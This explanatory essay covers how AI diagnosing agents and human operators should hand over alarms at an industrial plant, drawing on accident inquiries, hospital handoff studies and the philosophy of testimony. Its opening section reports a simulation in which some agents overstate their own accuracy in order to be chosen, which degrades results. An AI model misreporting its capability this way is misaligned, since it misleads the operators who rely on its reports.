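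### Why self-declared quality can mislead

Suppose the plant has several diagnosing agents and sends each alarm to the one with the best stated accuracy. Prakash simulated this situation with ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality honestly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which put them at the top of the ranking. Over 100 tasks for each method, the average quality of the output was:

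| How the system chose an agent | Average quality |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| By self-declared quality | 0.55 |
| By true quality | 0.95 |

Self-declared scores did worse than chance because every task went to an agent that overstated its quality. The set-up nearly guarantees that result, so the test in which Prakash varied the conditions is more informative. In that test, self-declared scores did worse than random choice in 10 of 36 configurations, mostly those in which at least 30% of the agents exaggerated greatly. In the other configurations, the scores could still be useful, though never as useful as true quality.

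The simulation also assumes that someone knows the true quality. Prakash's protocol has labels for scores that an outside party attested or benchmarked, but no working system for producing such scores. In a small test with three versions of Claude, choosing by self-declared scores gave an average mark of 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random and choosing the truly best model both gave 9.30. The test had only ten tasks, so it can't show that verified scores help.

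A plant can get better scores without an outside party by recording what mechanics find when they open each machine and ranking the diagnosing agents by how often they were right. Prakash's protocol has a label for scores that come from observed performance, so a router can prefer those to the scores agents give themselves.

### How dependency records support withdrawal

Suppose the operator gets a normal hand reading at 03:05, and a technician then finds a loose cable on the vibration sensor. By then, several people and agents may have acted on the diagnosis. Someone has to find everything that depended on the 01:55 reading without discarding the rest.

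In 1979, long before language models, Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores every conclusion with the statements that directly justified it. Each statement is either "in" (believed) or "out". When a premise goes out, the program follows the justifications and removes any conclusion that is no longer justified.

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead labelled each statement with the basic assumptions on which it ultimately rests, so that a program can check it without tracing every intermediate step. For the pump, the labels could be:

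| Statement | Assumptions it rests on |
|---|---|
| The sensor reported 7.9 mm/s | None |
| The pump is vibrating heavily | The sensor works |
| A bearing is worn | The sensor works; the agent's diagnosis is sound |
| Lubrication is overdue | The maintenance calendar is right |
| Six similar pumps need more frequent lubrication | The sensor works; the diagnosis is sound; poor lubrication caused the wear |
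| The pump is vibrating normally | The handheld meter works |

The pump cannot be vibrating both heavily and normally, so "the sensor works" and "the handheld meter works" cannot both be true. De Kleer calls such a combination a "nogood", and the program stores it so that nobody relies on both again. The program doesn't choose between them, but the loose cable shows which instrument to disbelieve. De Kleer had used the same approach to find faults in electronic circuits, where he assumed that each component worked and a contradiction narrowed the fault to a few of them.

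The program then drops the three statements that depend on the sensor working and keeps the other three. The overdue lubrication stays on the list of jobs, as it should. The first statement also stays, because the sensor did report 7.9 mm/s, even though the figure was wrong.

A statement can have several sets of assumptions, and it stands as long as one set holds. If a mechanic had also heard the bearing grinding, "a bearing is worn" would have a second set, and the claim would stand without the sensor. Its 70% probability would still need recalculating, because these labels record a claim's assumptions, not how probable it is.

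### Following the links all the way

Conversations between people and language models don't come with such labels. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, use a language model to read each utterance and extract what it claims and which earlier claims it rests on. An ordinary program stores the result as a map and answers queries without calling a model. When someone withdraws a claim, it collects the affected ones in rounds:

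$$X_0 = \{\text{claims that rest directly on the withdrawn one}\}$$

$$X_{k+1} = X_k \cup \{\text{claims that rest directly on something in } X_k\}$$

It stops when a round adds nothing. For the 01:55 reading, this gives:

1. The diagnosis, which used the reading.
2. The log line, which came from the diagnosis.
3. The work order to replace the bearing, which cites the log line.
4. The new lubrication interval for six pumps, which the planner based on the work order.

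A program that stopped after the first round would correct the diagnosis but leave "the pump has a bearing failure" in the log, where people read it. He and colleagues compared the two approaches on 64 scenarios built from case files, using correct maps. The first round alone found exactly the right claims in 13 scenarios, and the full search did so in all 64.

With a correct map the full search can't fail, so the score of 64 confirms that the program works more than it tests the idea. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it received only the relevant chain of reasoning, and 61 when it received a text about 90 times longer. For a short log, an operator could ask a model instead. But the program gives the same answer every time and takes less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns of conversation.

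The benefit also depends on whether a premise has changed. He and colleagues compared their system with a search that retrieves relevant passages, using questions about 20 long conversations. On questions where someone had later revised a premise, their system scored 0.249 and the search scored 0.202. Where every premise still held, their system scored 0.347 and the search scored 0.353, which was not a significant difference.

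The weak point is the map of links between records, which a language model can get wrong. In a scripted conversation among three engineers tracing a cascade of software failures, the best model labelled 63% of the turns exactly right, but only 30% on the four turns where the status of a claim changed. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But on a logic benchmark with clearly stated edits, GPT-4o removed the right premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. A pipeline of agents doesn't need a model to infer the links, because the software that passes the reading to the diagnosing agent can log that link itself.

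In the map, a claim counts as grounded only if all of its recorded supports still hold. If the mechanic's report and the sensor reading are recorded as two supports for one entry, withdrawing the sensor reading leaves the entry ungrounded, even if the mechanic's report would be enough on its own. To keep the claim, someone has to record the mechanic's report as a separate argument for the same conclusion.

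### What to do with the withdrawn claims

The loose cable removes the reason to suspect the bearing, but it does not show that the bearing is sound. De Kleer warns against confusing a lack of belief in a statement with belief in its opposite. The normal hand reading is the evidence that the bearing is probably fine. If the technician had found the cable before anyone took that reading, the right entry would have been "condition of the bearing unknown".

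He and colleagues keep withdrawn claims in the map and label them, for example as abandoned. The plant's system should do the same and add the reason and the time. If it deletes them, a planner who finds an old printout of the work order can't learn that anyone withdrew the claim. PROV's own "invalidation" helps only a little, because it marks the end of an entity, such as an offer that expires. Wang and colleagues redefine it to cover a record that still exists but that nobody should rely on any longer, and this definition fits the 7.9 mm/s figure.

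Withdrawing a claim doesn't undo what people did because of it. The new bearing may already be on order, and the planner may have changed the lubrication schedule. The graph records which agent or person is responsible for each activity, and therefore who needs to hear about the sensor. It doesn't track copies made outside it, such as a log line someone pasted into an email.

### Why written reasoning is an incomplete record

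An agent's explanation can leave out something it acted on or cite a passage it didn't use. If the diagnosing agent writes "vibration is high, so the bearing is probably worn", a program filling in the map from that explanation could record that the diagnosis rests only on the vibration reading, even if the agent also used something else. Wang and colleagues therefore treat written reasoning as the agent's declaration, not as an observation of how it reached its answer.

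A model may also answer without writing out any reasoning. If an agent diagnoses a pump this way, there is no written reasoning to extract its grounds from.

Rerunning the agent gives better evidence. Suppose the diagnosing agent had also read a report of a bearing failure on another pump but didn't mention it in its explanation. A tester could run the diagnosis twenty times with the report and twenty times without. If the average confidence in bearing wear was 70% with the report and 50% without it, the diagnosis depended on the report. This is too slow for every item behind every claim, but feasible for a diagnosis that led to a shutdown.

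For everyday withdrawal, the software can assume that a claim rests on everything the agent read while producing it. When the vibration sensor fails, the system flags the diagnosis even if the agent's explanation never mentioned vibration. This cautious approach causes false alarms. If an agent reads two hundred records for each diagnosis, the system will flag the diagnosis whenever any one of those records turns out to be wrong. Giving each agent only the records it needs makes the flags more useful.

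## How to hand over between an agent and a human shift

A system that can trace every claim back to its sensor still leaves the night operator to notice the claim, understand it and take charge of it. Industrial plants worked out how people should do this for one another long before AI agents existed, often after an accident. HSE, the UK's Health and Safety Executive, divides the job into three steps:

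1. The outgoing side prepares.
2. The two sides exchange the information that the task needs.
3. The incoming side cross-checks that information as it takes over responsibility.

HSE advises people to do the exchange face to face, in speech and in writing, and to share responsibility for it. What they cover should depend on what the incoming staff need to know. For the second step, the agents at the pump wrote only a single line in a log.

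People neglect preparation and cross-checking too. Wilkinson and Lardner (2012), in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, complain that companies concentrate on the meeting and forget what should come before and after it. They suggest up to 30 minutes for a typical handoff on a 12-hour shift, and list the handoffs that carry the most risk:

- after a long absence
- between experienced and inexperienced staff
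- during a plant upset
- when maintenance runs across a shift change
- when someone has overridden a safety system, or it is out of action

An agent that starts every session with no memory is always like someone returning from a long absence. The pump alarm also counts as an upset, so this handoff deserves more time than a routine one.

### What failed to cross in three accidents

*Shift Handover*, by Ross, summarises the public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people. The inquiry found that nobody passed on the state of the condensate pumps at the shift change, and operators then started the one that was out of service. The failed handoff was one of many causes, but it fits a pattern, because HSE reports that most accidents involving a failed shift handoff also involved planned maintenance. HSE advises plants to finish maintenance within one shift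 where they can.

Before the 2005 explosion that killed fifteen people at BP's Texas City refinery, the night shift had begun starting up a unit, and the day shift needed to know which steps were complete. The operator who had done the work left early, so the handoff was short and did not include him. His log entries were brief and ambiguous, and the day shift misread them. Nobody had marked the completed steps on the start-up procedure either. Ross reports that BP had no rule for what operators must communicate at shift changes. Later, two operators interpreted a spoken message about product routing differently, and one manually opened a valve that the other had closed.

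At the Buncefield fuel depot, also in 2005, control room staff were mistaken about which pipeline was filling which tank, and a tank overflowed. Unlike Texas City, the depot followed several of the recommended practices. The supervisors met face to face, kept logs and had the tank displays in front of them. But the handoff log had no agreed space for the busiest of the three pipelines, and the supervisors didn't have to go through the displays together. The meetings lasted about ten minutes. When time was short, supervisors passed information on orally instead of writing it down.

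The misunderstanding at Buncefield persisted through more than one shift change. Wilkinson and Lardner warn that this can happen when the same two people hand a job back and forth, because nobody new looks at it. An agent that writes notes in the evening and reads them in the morning has the same weakness.

An alert receiver can't make up for such gaps. Ross points out that incoming staff don't know what to ask if nobody has logged the key facts. (He works for a company that sells electronic shift logs, but the point holds for any kind of log.)

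### The five parts of I-PASS

Hospitals have the best-tested format for a handoff. I-PASS is a memory aid for five things that doctors should cover, in this order. The pump column shows how the same order might work for an alarm:

| Part | For a patient | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, needs watching or unstable | Needs a decision tonight |
| Patient summary | History, present state and plan | Vibration 7.9 mm/s at 01:55, usually 2.5; bearing wear 70%, faulty sensor 25%, other causes 5%; one sensor only |
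| Action list | What the receiver has to do | Take a handheld reading |
| Situation awareness and contingency | What may happen, and what to do then | If the reading is normal, have the sensor checked; if it is high, call the vibration analyst about stopping the pump |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the main points | The operator states what they will do and why |

Starmer and colleagues (2014) compared error rates at nine hospitals before and after they introduced I-PASS. Research nurses reviewed medical records and orders every day of the week to find errors. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events, meaning avoidable harm to patients, fell by 30%, according to *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022). The starting rates were about 24 errors and 4 preventable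 adverse events per 100 admissions, so there were five or six fewer errors and about one fewer case of harm per 100 admissions.

That is a large effect for a communication programme, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the programme caused all of it. Staff may have become more experienced over the same months, or a hospital may have changed something else. The comparison also can't show which part of the programme helped. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues, 2016) lists two hours of teaching, an hour of simulation, job aids, and senior doctors who observed and assessed handoffs, all alongside the memory aid. A designer who puts the five headings into an agent's prompt copies the memory aid, which is the easiest part, but not the training or observation that came with it.

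Stenquist and colleagues adapted I-PASS for orthopaedic surgery and examined 705 written handoffs, the last of them 18 months after the change. Eight of the nine elements they looked for appeared more often after the change. But they found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between about 1,000 patients from before the change and about 1,000 from after it.

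The study may have been too small (Starmer and colleagues had more than 10,000 patients), and readmissions depend on many things besides handoffs. The quality measure recorded whether each element was present but not whether it was accurate, so a completed form with a wrong diagnosis would have scored well. Staff marked only 1.6% of patients as needing watching, which the researchers think is too few. Staff also filled in the contingency part less often over time.

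*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a less successful written tool at a hospital in Atlanta. Staff used it only 45% of the time during the pilot and abandoned it afterwards, although 79% of those surveyed were satisfied with handoffs at the time. In interviews, 13 clinicians explained that the tool required an entry for every patient, including the stable ones, while a night doctor covering perhaps a hundred patients wanted to know which few had worried the day team. Some day staff suspected that nobody read what they wrote. They preferred the hospital's chat system, partly because it let them confirm that the receiver had got the message.

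For a plant, this means operators' satisfaction is poor evidence that a handoff works. A better test would be to count how often they open the record and how often they then take the listed action.

### Read-back

Doctors without handoff training rarely follow this order. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) reports on 30 doctors in Geneva, only two of them with any handoff training, who were recorded handing over invented patients at the start of a simulated night shift. They began with the patient's history instead of the severity in 97% of cases, and gave no contingencies in 54%. Some of those omissions were reasonable, because the senior doctors who wrote the model answers also gave none for three of the eight patients.

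The doctors passed on about half the information that the senior doctors considered essential. Supervisors averaged 6.5 more years of experience than residents but did no better, so experience alone doesn't seem to improve handovers.

Senders also overestimate how much the receiver has understood. Chang and colleagues reported in 2010 that doctors in training overestimate how well their handoffs work. In Huber and colleagues' summary of the finding, the doctors failed to get the most important point about a patient across in 60% of cases, although they were convinced that they had. An agent's status message "operator informed" is no better evidence that the operator understood, since it shows only that the agent sent something.

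Read-back tests understanding directly. In *Human factors* (2025), Western Australia's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety sets out the steps for safety-critical messages, under the name "repeat-back":

1. The sender gets the receiver's attention and delivers the message.
2. The receiver repeats the message as heard.
3. The sender confirms it or corrects it.

Repeating a message back catches misheard numbers, but an operator can repeat "bearing wear, 70%" without having taken in that the sensor may be broken. The synthesis step in I-PASS also requires the receiver to pick out what matters. An operator who says "I'll take a handheld reading before I touch the pump, because the sensor may be wrong" has clearly understood the problem.

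In the Geneva simulation, all 30 doctors asked questions about the patients they received, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient. The nine-hospital study tested read-back as part of a package, so its separate effect is unknown. Read-back also takes time. The emergency staff whom Heilman and colleagues interviewed wanted a single read-back at the end, with a sentence or two per patient. That should work for a few patients, but with twenty open alarms it would mostly test the operator's memory. The Australian guidance puts the limit of short-term memory at between five and nine items, so it makes sense to ask for a read-back only on items that need a decision.

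Read-back also misses the sender's own mistakes, because it only compares what the receiver heard with what the sender meant. If the summarising agent writes "the pump has a bearing failure" and the operator repeats those words, the agent will confirm them. The software should therefore compare the operator's words with the diagnosing agent's original record. Even then, a perfect read-back shows only that the operator understood the diagnosis, so HSE's third step is still necessary. One of Heilman's participants objected that nobody truly knows what is going on with a patient before seeing them, and the same applies to an operator who has not yet inspected the pump.

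### Loaded wording and misleading leads

Two handoffs can contain the same facts and leave different impressions. Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, played recordings of three handoffs to 169 residents and medical students. They based the recordings on real handoffs that contained biased remarks, and randomly replaced some with neutral versions. In one biased version, a patient had halved her dose because she thought her blood sugar was low, "but never actually checked". In the neutral version, she had halved it after symptoms of low blood sugar.

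Participants wrote down three key points after each recording. After a biased handoff, 53% included a biased phrase or a subjective comment about the patient, compared with 14% after a neutral one. Biased wording also made their attitudes towards the patients less positive. Its effect on memory was less clear. Overall, 88% answered a question about the clinical content correctly after a biased handoff and 92% after a neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the wording blamed the patient or the family, the figures were 77% and 93%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The biased recordings were also 16 seconds longer on average and more colloquial, so bias may not account for the whole effect.

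The paper reports that I-PASS reduced preventable adverse events by 23%, but that figure is for medical errors. The mistake shows how a number can become separated from what it measures.

An agent that tidies an operator's notes has to remove remarks that blame the equipment, such as "that useless sensor is at it again," which would probably stick in an operator's mind better than the reading. But it should keep "this sensor has been odd since the repair in March," because that is evidence about the sensor.

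In *The impact of the framing effect on performance* (2025), Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan tested how a plausible but misleading detail in a handoff affects diagnosis. They gave 34 anaesthetic doctors a written handoff for a simulated patient, randomly described as either healthy or severely asthmatic. A mucus plug then blocked the patient's breathing tube, which can look like an asthma attack. The researchers expected the asthma description to delay the correct diagnosis, but the median time to reach it was 240 seconds in both groups.

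This is weak evidence that such leads are harmless. Timing began when the patient's oxygen started to fall, at 120 seconds, and the simulation stopped at 360, so no recorded time could exceed 240 seconds. At least half of each group reached that limit, so neither group's median could have been higher. Only 13 of the 34 doctors removed the blocked tube. Nine of the 17 who read about asthma considered the correct diagnosis, compared with 12 of the other 17, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. It is still unknown whether an operator who reads "bearing" first is slower to suspect the sensor, but a plant could test this in its own simulator.

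### Handoff notes written by AI

Early attempts to have language models write handoff notes fell short of doctors' own. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, used 1,600 emergency records to train and test a system built on Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Three doctors rated the AI's notes and the original doctors' notes for 50 patients. The AI's notes scored higher on automatic measures, which compare a note's wording and content with a reference, but the doctors rated them lower on every measure of quality. In 8.7% of their ratings, they judged that gaps in the AI's notes could create a significant risk to the patient. They found no such risk from gaps in the human notes.

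*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, July 2026) reported the opposite result. GPT-4o, by then an old model, wrote one-sentence summaries of patients' histories for 99 emergency visits. Emergency doctors compared each summary with the treating doctor's own sentence, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38.

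| Average rating out of 5 | AI, 2024 | Doctors, 2024 | AI, 2026 | Doctors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.52 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 | 3.88 | 3.21 |

Results can be compared only within each study, because the tasks and raters differed. The 2026 result probably overstates how well the AI did against the doctors. The treating doctors had spoken to their patients, but the reviewers saw only the notes that the AI had seen, so they could mistake a true detail a doctor had learned from a patient for an invention. Only one reviewer rated each case.

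Neither study rated whether a note kept the doubts or showed where a statement came from. A remark by one of Golchini's reviewers suggests what such ratings might find. The human's and the AI's summaries of one patient both said that he had had a clot in a vein of the brain. Doctors had been concerned about one at first, but the final scan did not appear to show it. The reviewer noticed this and rated the two summaries as equally good, which was fair, since both made the same mistake. They reported a suspected problem as a confirmed one, as "the pump has a bearing failure" does.

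Golchini and colleagues also found that, in early trials, the model presented old conditions as new complaints and attributed earlier test results to the current visit. Giving it three similar cases as examples reduced these timing errors but did not remove them. The researchers propose linking each statement to the excerpt that supports it so that a doctor can check it quickly, but they have not tested this.

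Paediatric nurses have also reviewed 117 AI summaries of operations. Hagland (2026), in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, reports that AI could make the surgeons' notes clearer but that questions remained about accuracy and timeliness. A well-written account of the pump at 01:55 may be wrong by 02:50, and clear writing makes an outdated note harder to spot.

### From the agent to the operator

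Hospital evidence can't settle how a plant should do this, but together with the accident reports it supports a definite procedure. Before alerting anyone, the diagnosing agent should read the sensor again and update its record. The message should begin with the decision, because the operator may stop reading after one line, and should give the doubt that affects the decision before the diagnosis:

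"The cooling-water pump needs a decision tonight. It needs a handheld reading before anyone stops it, because the sensor may be faulty (25%). Bearing wear is the most likely cause (70%). This is based on one sensor, read at 01:55."

An item like this needs a spoken alert or an alarm as well as a log entry, since the line about the pump sat unread for forty minutes. The spoken alert should include only the first two sentences. Readings, times and links belong in writing, where the operator can go back to them. Routine items should stay in the log without an alert, or the operator will soon treat the alerts as the Atlanta doctors treated their tool.

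HSE's two-way exchange requires that the operator be able to ask questions. If the operator asks why the sensor might be faulty, the agent should answer from the record instead of writing a new explanation. If the record has no answer, the agent should name the vibration analyst.

As the receiver, the operator does the read-back. One spoken sentence is enough, and the software can check that it matches the record on the action and the main doubt. If the operator says "bearing's going, I'm shutting it down", that leaves out the doubt about the sensor, so the software should mention it before accepting the handoff. Responsibility passes to the operator when the read-back is complete, and the log should record that moment. If nobody has responded after, say, ten minutes, the system should call the shift supervisor.

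The operator then cross-checks by looking at the live trend and taking the handheld reading. If the agents and the operator had followed this procedure, the reading could have come soon after 02:10 instead of at 03:05.

### From the operator to the agent

Suppose the operator ends the shift by telling the agent, "The pump's fine, ignore that sensor." A person who knew the pump would understand this, but an agent might record "the pump is fine" as an observation and ignore the sensor permanently, even after a technician has repaired the cable.

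The agent can make preparation easier by keeping a list of open items through the night, so that a tired operator only has to correct it and add what the instruments don't show. According to a checklist developed for the Mars rover missions, which Wilkinson and Lardner reproduce, staff should record problems, hypotheses and intentions as well as events, and leave some blank fields for unusual occurrences. Operators already do some of this unprompted. Ross describes a study of a week's logs from an oil platform, in which people had written down suspicions they had been unable to test about the causes of faults.

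The operator should first tell the agent whatever changes how it must behave, which here is that the vibration sensor is unreliable until someone repairs its cable. The operator should then give the evidence, which is a normal handheld reading at 03:05 and the loose cable the technician found. Finally, the operator should give the plan, such as a repair at 09:00, and say what the agent should do if another sensor shows a problem before the repair.

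Speaking suits the operator at this point because people under pressure tend to say things instead of writing them down, as the supervisors at Buncefield did. The agent can turn the spoken account into a record and keep the original words with it. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, compared language models on a similar task using artificial transcripts. Real operators mumble, hedge and refer to earlier events without naming them, so a plant should test its system on its own recordings.

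This time the agent does the read-back. It should state what it has recorded and what it will do: "I will raise no alarms from the vibration sensor until the cable repair is closed. The motor sensor's alarms stay on." Repeating the operator's sentence word for word would catch a transcription error, but it wouldn't show that the agent had interpreted the sentence correctly. An operator who is about to go home may approve anything that ends in "Correct?", so for the riskiest item it is safer to ask an open question that can't be answered with a reflexive yes, such as "When should I start trusting the sensor again?"

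The agent then checks the account against what it can see. It can confirm that the pump is running, the motor sensor still looks normal and a work order for the cable exists. It should do this while the outgoing operator is still on site, because a discrepancy is much harder to resolve once the person who knows the answer has gone home, as the day shift at Texas City found.

Human shifts should brief each other directly, not only through the agent. If the night operator briefs the agent and the agent briefs the morning operator, each person has completed a handoff, but the two have never spoken. Wilkinson and Lardner describe a nuclear plant where, after the individual handoffs, both shifts stand around the control desks for about 15 minutes and go through expected events and continuing work. The agent's list of open items could be on the screen at such a meeting so that the night operator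 can point out any errors.

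## When to rely on a received claim and when to check it

HSE advises incoming staff to cross-check what they hear, but a receiver who rechecked everything would only repeat the previous shift's work, so the night operator has to take most of the log on trust. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for what people learn from someone else's word, and they discuss when people may rely on it.

### Trust by default or trust with reasons

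On one view, a receiver may believe a speaker without first checking that the speaker is reliable. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, quotes Tyler Burge's well-known 1993 version, which says that people are entitled to accept anything that is presented as true and that they understand, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". On this version, they don't have to look for such reasons. Herbert reads it as saying that only reasons already available to them can cancel the entitlement.

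The other camp wants reasons before trusting a speaker. David Hume's essay on miracles (Renascence Editions) rests all trust in witnesses on "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, C.A.J. Coady objected that nobody has made enough observations, because people lack the time to confirm most of what they have heard about history or medicine. If they ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, they then need someone to vouch for Bill.

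Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that nobody can check testimony as a whole, and asks only that hearers assess the particular speaker each time. This assessment can be light, because hearers may presume that speakers are sincere, and right about everyday matters such as what they had for breakfast, as long as they stay alert for signs to the contrary. On subjects that people often get wrong, hearers need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Bearing diagnosis is one of those subjects.

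| View | What the receiver needs | For the log line about the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Burge, Coady | No stronger reason for doubt | Nothing the operator knows counts against it |
| Hume | Experience that testimony usually proves true | Past log lines have mostly been right |
| Fricker | An assessment of this speaker, including competence on hard subjects | The operator knows how well this agent diagnoses pumps |
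| Jennifer Lackey's compromise | Some reason to trust, plus a speaker who really is reliable | The operator has modest grounds, and the pipeline works |

The two views differ less in the pump case than the table suggests. An experienced operator knows that most alarms from monitoring systems turn out to be uninformative, which is a stronger reason for doubt in Burge's sense, so they need some evidence for the diagnosis on either view. The dispute matters more for an operator in their first week or an agent that starts every session with no memory. Neither has a reason for doubt, so they may believe the diagnosis under Burge's principle but not under Fricker's.

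Herbert defends default trust on grounds that don't apply to agents. He argues that people mostly tell the truth because lying brings shame and punishment, so believing them blindly mostly leads to true beliefs, just as someone who wants a red marble can pick without looking from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. But nobody can shame a summarising agent, and dishonesty isn't the problem anyway. Most machine alarms are false, so believing them blindly would mostly lead to false beliefs.

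Watching for a suspicious manner wouldn't help much either. Herbert cites a review of lie-detection experiments, typically with equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, in which people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Fricker adds that an honest mistake is harder to detect than a lie. Operators do better to compare the claim with what they already know, for example that this sensor has behaved oddly since the repair in March.

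### What a relay can pass on

The summarising agent never examined the pump. Some philosophers would conclude that nobody can learn about the bearing from that agent, because speakers can pass on only the knowledge or warrant they have. Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* quotes in full Lackey's best-known counterexample. Stella, a creationist teacher, thinks her pupils should hear what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable sources and teaches that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, yet her pupils seem to come to know it from her.

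Defenders of the transmission view reply that somebody further back did know. The knowledge merely skipped a link, as Graham and Bachman (2019) phrase this reply in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*. Carter and Nickel therefore imagine a chain without such a person. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence would refute his faith, two equally religious colleagues replicate the result, and Stella teaches it, but none of them believes the particle exists. If Stella's students still learn that it does, they are the first in the chain to know.

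Lackey's explanation is that Stella's words are reliable, whatever she believes. On this account, an agent summarising a diagnosis doesn't need to understand bearings, provided that its summary changes when the diagnosis does.

Graham and Bachman also collect the opposite cases, in which the speaker knows something but the hearer fails to learn it. In one, Jill sees an orca and tells Phil, but she would have told him this even if she hadn't seen one, because she wants to promote a whale-watching business. The summarising agent has no such motive, but it might also write the same line however sure the diagnosing agent was. The operator therefore can't learn from that line that the diagnosis is well supported, even when it is.

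Even those who favor trusting received claims don't think that passing a claim on makes it stronger. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes Burge's view that the perceptual processes involved in learning from others work like memory, preserving a claim but adding "no force" to its justification.

### Semantic laundering and the self-licensing theorem

Software can make a claim look stronger just by moving it. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering, and their definition has four conditions:

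1. A claim starts with weak warrant.
2. It passes through a boundary, such as a tool call or another model.
3. It comes out with strong warrant.
4. No new observation or validated inference rule came in along the way.

"Strong" in the third condition has to mean the status that the software records, because the actual warrant can't have changed under the paper's own definition.

They go on to argue that common agent designs make a circular version of this inevitable. The argument assumes three things about a system:

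- It treats the outputs of agents and of tools as interchangeable statements.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It gives each statement a status (assert it, assert it conditionally, or refuse), and statements from language models may influence that status.

Under these assumptions, they claim, no system can avoid circular justification. They call this the theorem of inevitable self-licensing. Applied to the pump, the proof sketch runs as follows:

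1. The diagnosing agent generates the claim "a bearing is worn".
2. It sends the claim to an "expert" tool, which is really a second language model. The tool returns "the diagnosis is sound".
3. By the second assumption, the system files that reply as an observation.
4. By the third, the reply can raise the status of the original claim.
5. By the first, the reply and the claim are the same type of statement.
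6. So a statement has gained status from another of its own kind, produced by the same kind of process.

This is a weak proof of circularity. Two radiologists' opinions are also statements of one type, but we don't call a second opinion circular for that reason. The last step requires the two models to be the same process in some stronger sense, which none of the three assumptions provides. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because the third assumption only allows model outputs to influence a claim's status. A system whose agents never consult each other would satisfy that assumption without licensing anything.

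The second model had no data about the pump that the first lacked, so its agreement adds no observation, and neither would a more capable model's. A review is still worth having, because rereading the same data can expose a slip such as a misread unit. If the review finds none, the log should read "second model found no error", with the source type "generated". Romanchuk and Bondar recommend essentially this, and argue that it stops the laundering.

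For anything marked "confirmed", the receiver should ask what the confirming agent looked at. The agent added an observation if it read the motor sensor, but not if it only read the diagnosis.

### Whether a track record counts

Romanchuk and Bondar go further and treat every generated statement as weakly warranted. Their sample code labels all such output "weak", with the comment "always weak, regardless of channel". This rule doesn't follow from the theorem, and reliabilists would reject it. They hold, with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified when the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. If mechanics opened 500 machines and found the agent's diagnosis right in 460, a reliabilist would count its next diagnosis on a similar machine as well warranted.

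Romanchuk and Bondar don't discuss this case, but they hold that the quality of the component that generated a claim never affects the claim's status. They would probably reply that a record of 460 out of 500 describes the component and doesn't show an investigator which observations support tonight's diagnosis. They want every decision to be traceable to observations, and they don't count a language model as a validated rule.

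The reply is right about audits, but it doesn't settle what justifies believing a claim, because the scheme already depends on reliability when it accepts observations from sensors. We believe a vibration sensor because sensors of its type have usually been accurate. Tonight's sensor has a 25% chance of being faulty. A diagnosing agent that is right 92% of the time may well deserve more trust than that sensor, though its diagnosis can't be much better than the reading it starts from.

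The mechanics' 500 findings are also observations, even by the strict definition. If an agent has been right in 92% of such cases and now reports bearing wear, relying on that report is an ordinary inference from experience, of the kind Hume described. A designer can therefore keep the source type "generated" and still base the confidence on a measured record. The record must come from similar machines and the same model version, so updating the diagnosing agent partly resets it.

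### When a check is worth its cost

A probability lets the operator work out whether to check. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is right, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would catch the error, and $c$ the cost of the check. Acting without a check loses $(1-p)L$ on average. With a check, the average cost is $c + (1-p)(1-d)L$. The check is worth making when

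$$(1-p) \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose it costs €20,000 to stop the pump and open it for a bearing that turns out to be sound. Sending someone with a handheld meter first costs €1,000, including the delay, and would catch 90% of wrong diagnoses. If the stated confidence in the diagnosis is 70%, the expected saving from checking is $0.30 \times 0.9 \times 20{,}000 = 5{,}400$ euros, so the operator should check. Checking is worth its cost until confidence reaches about 94%. If the pipeline has inflated the figure to 98% by counting repeated reports as separate evidence, the expected saving appears to be only €360, and the operator would skip the check. If the true probability is still 70%, skipping it costs the plant €4,400 on average.

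The rule also shows why a claim has to be passed on with its alternatives. The 90% figure was slightly too high, because a handheld reading can reveal a faulty sensor but none of the "other causes". Even a perfect meter would catch only 25 of every 30 errors, which makes the saving 5,000. At the second pump described earlier, where the main alternative was a misaligned shaft, the same meter would catch only 2 of every 30.

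| Claim | Confidence | Chance the check catches an error | Loss if wrong | Expected saving | Check for €1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water pump | 70% | 90% | €20,000 | €5,400 | Yes |
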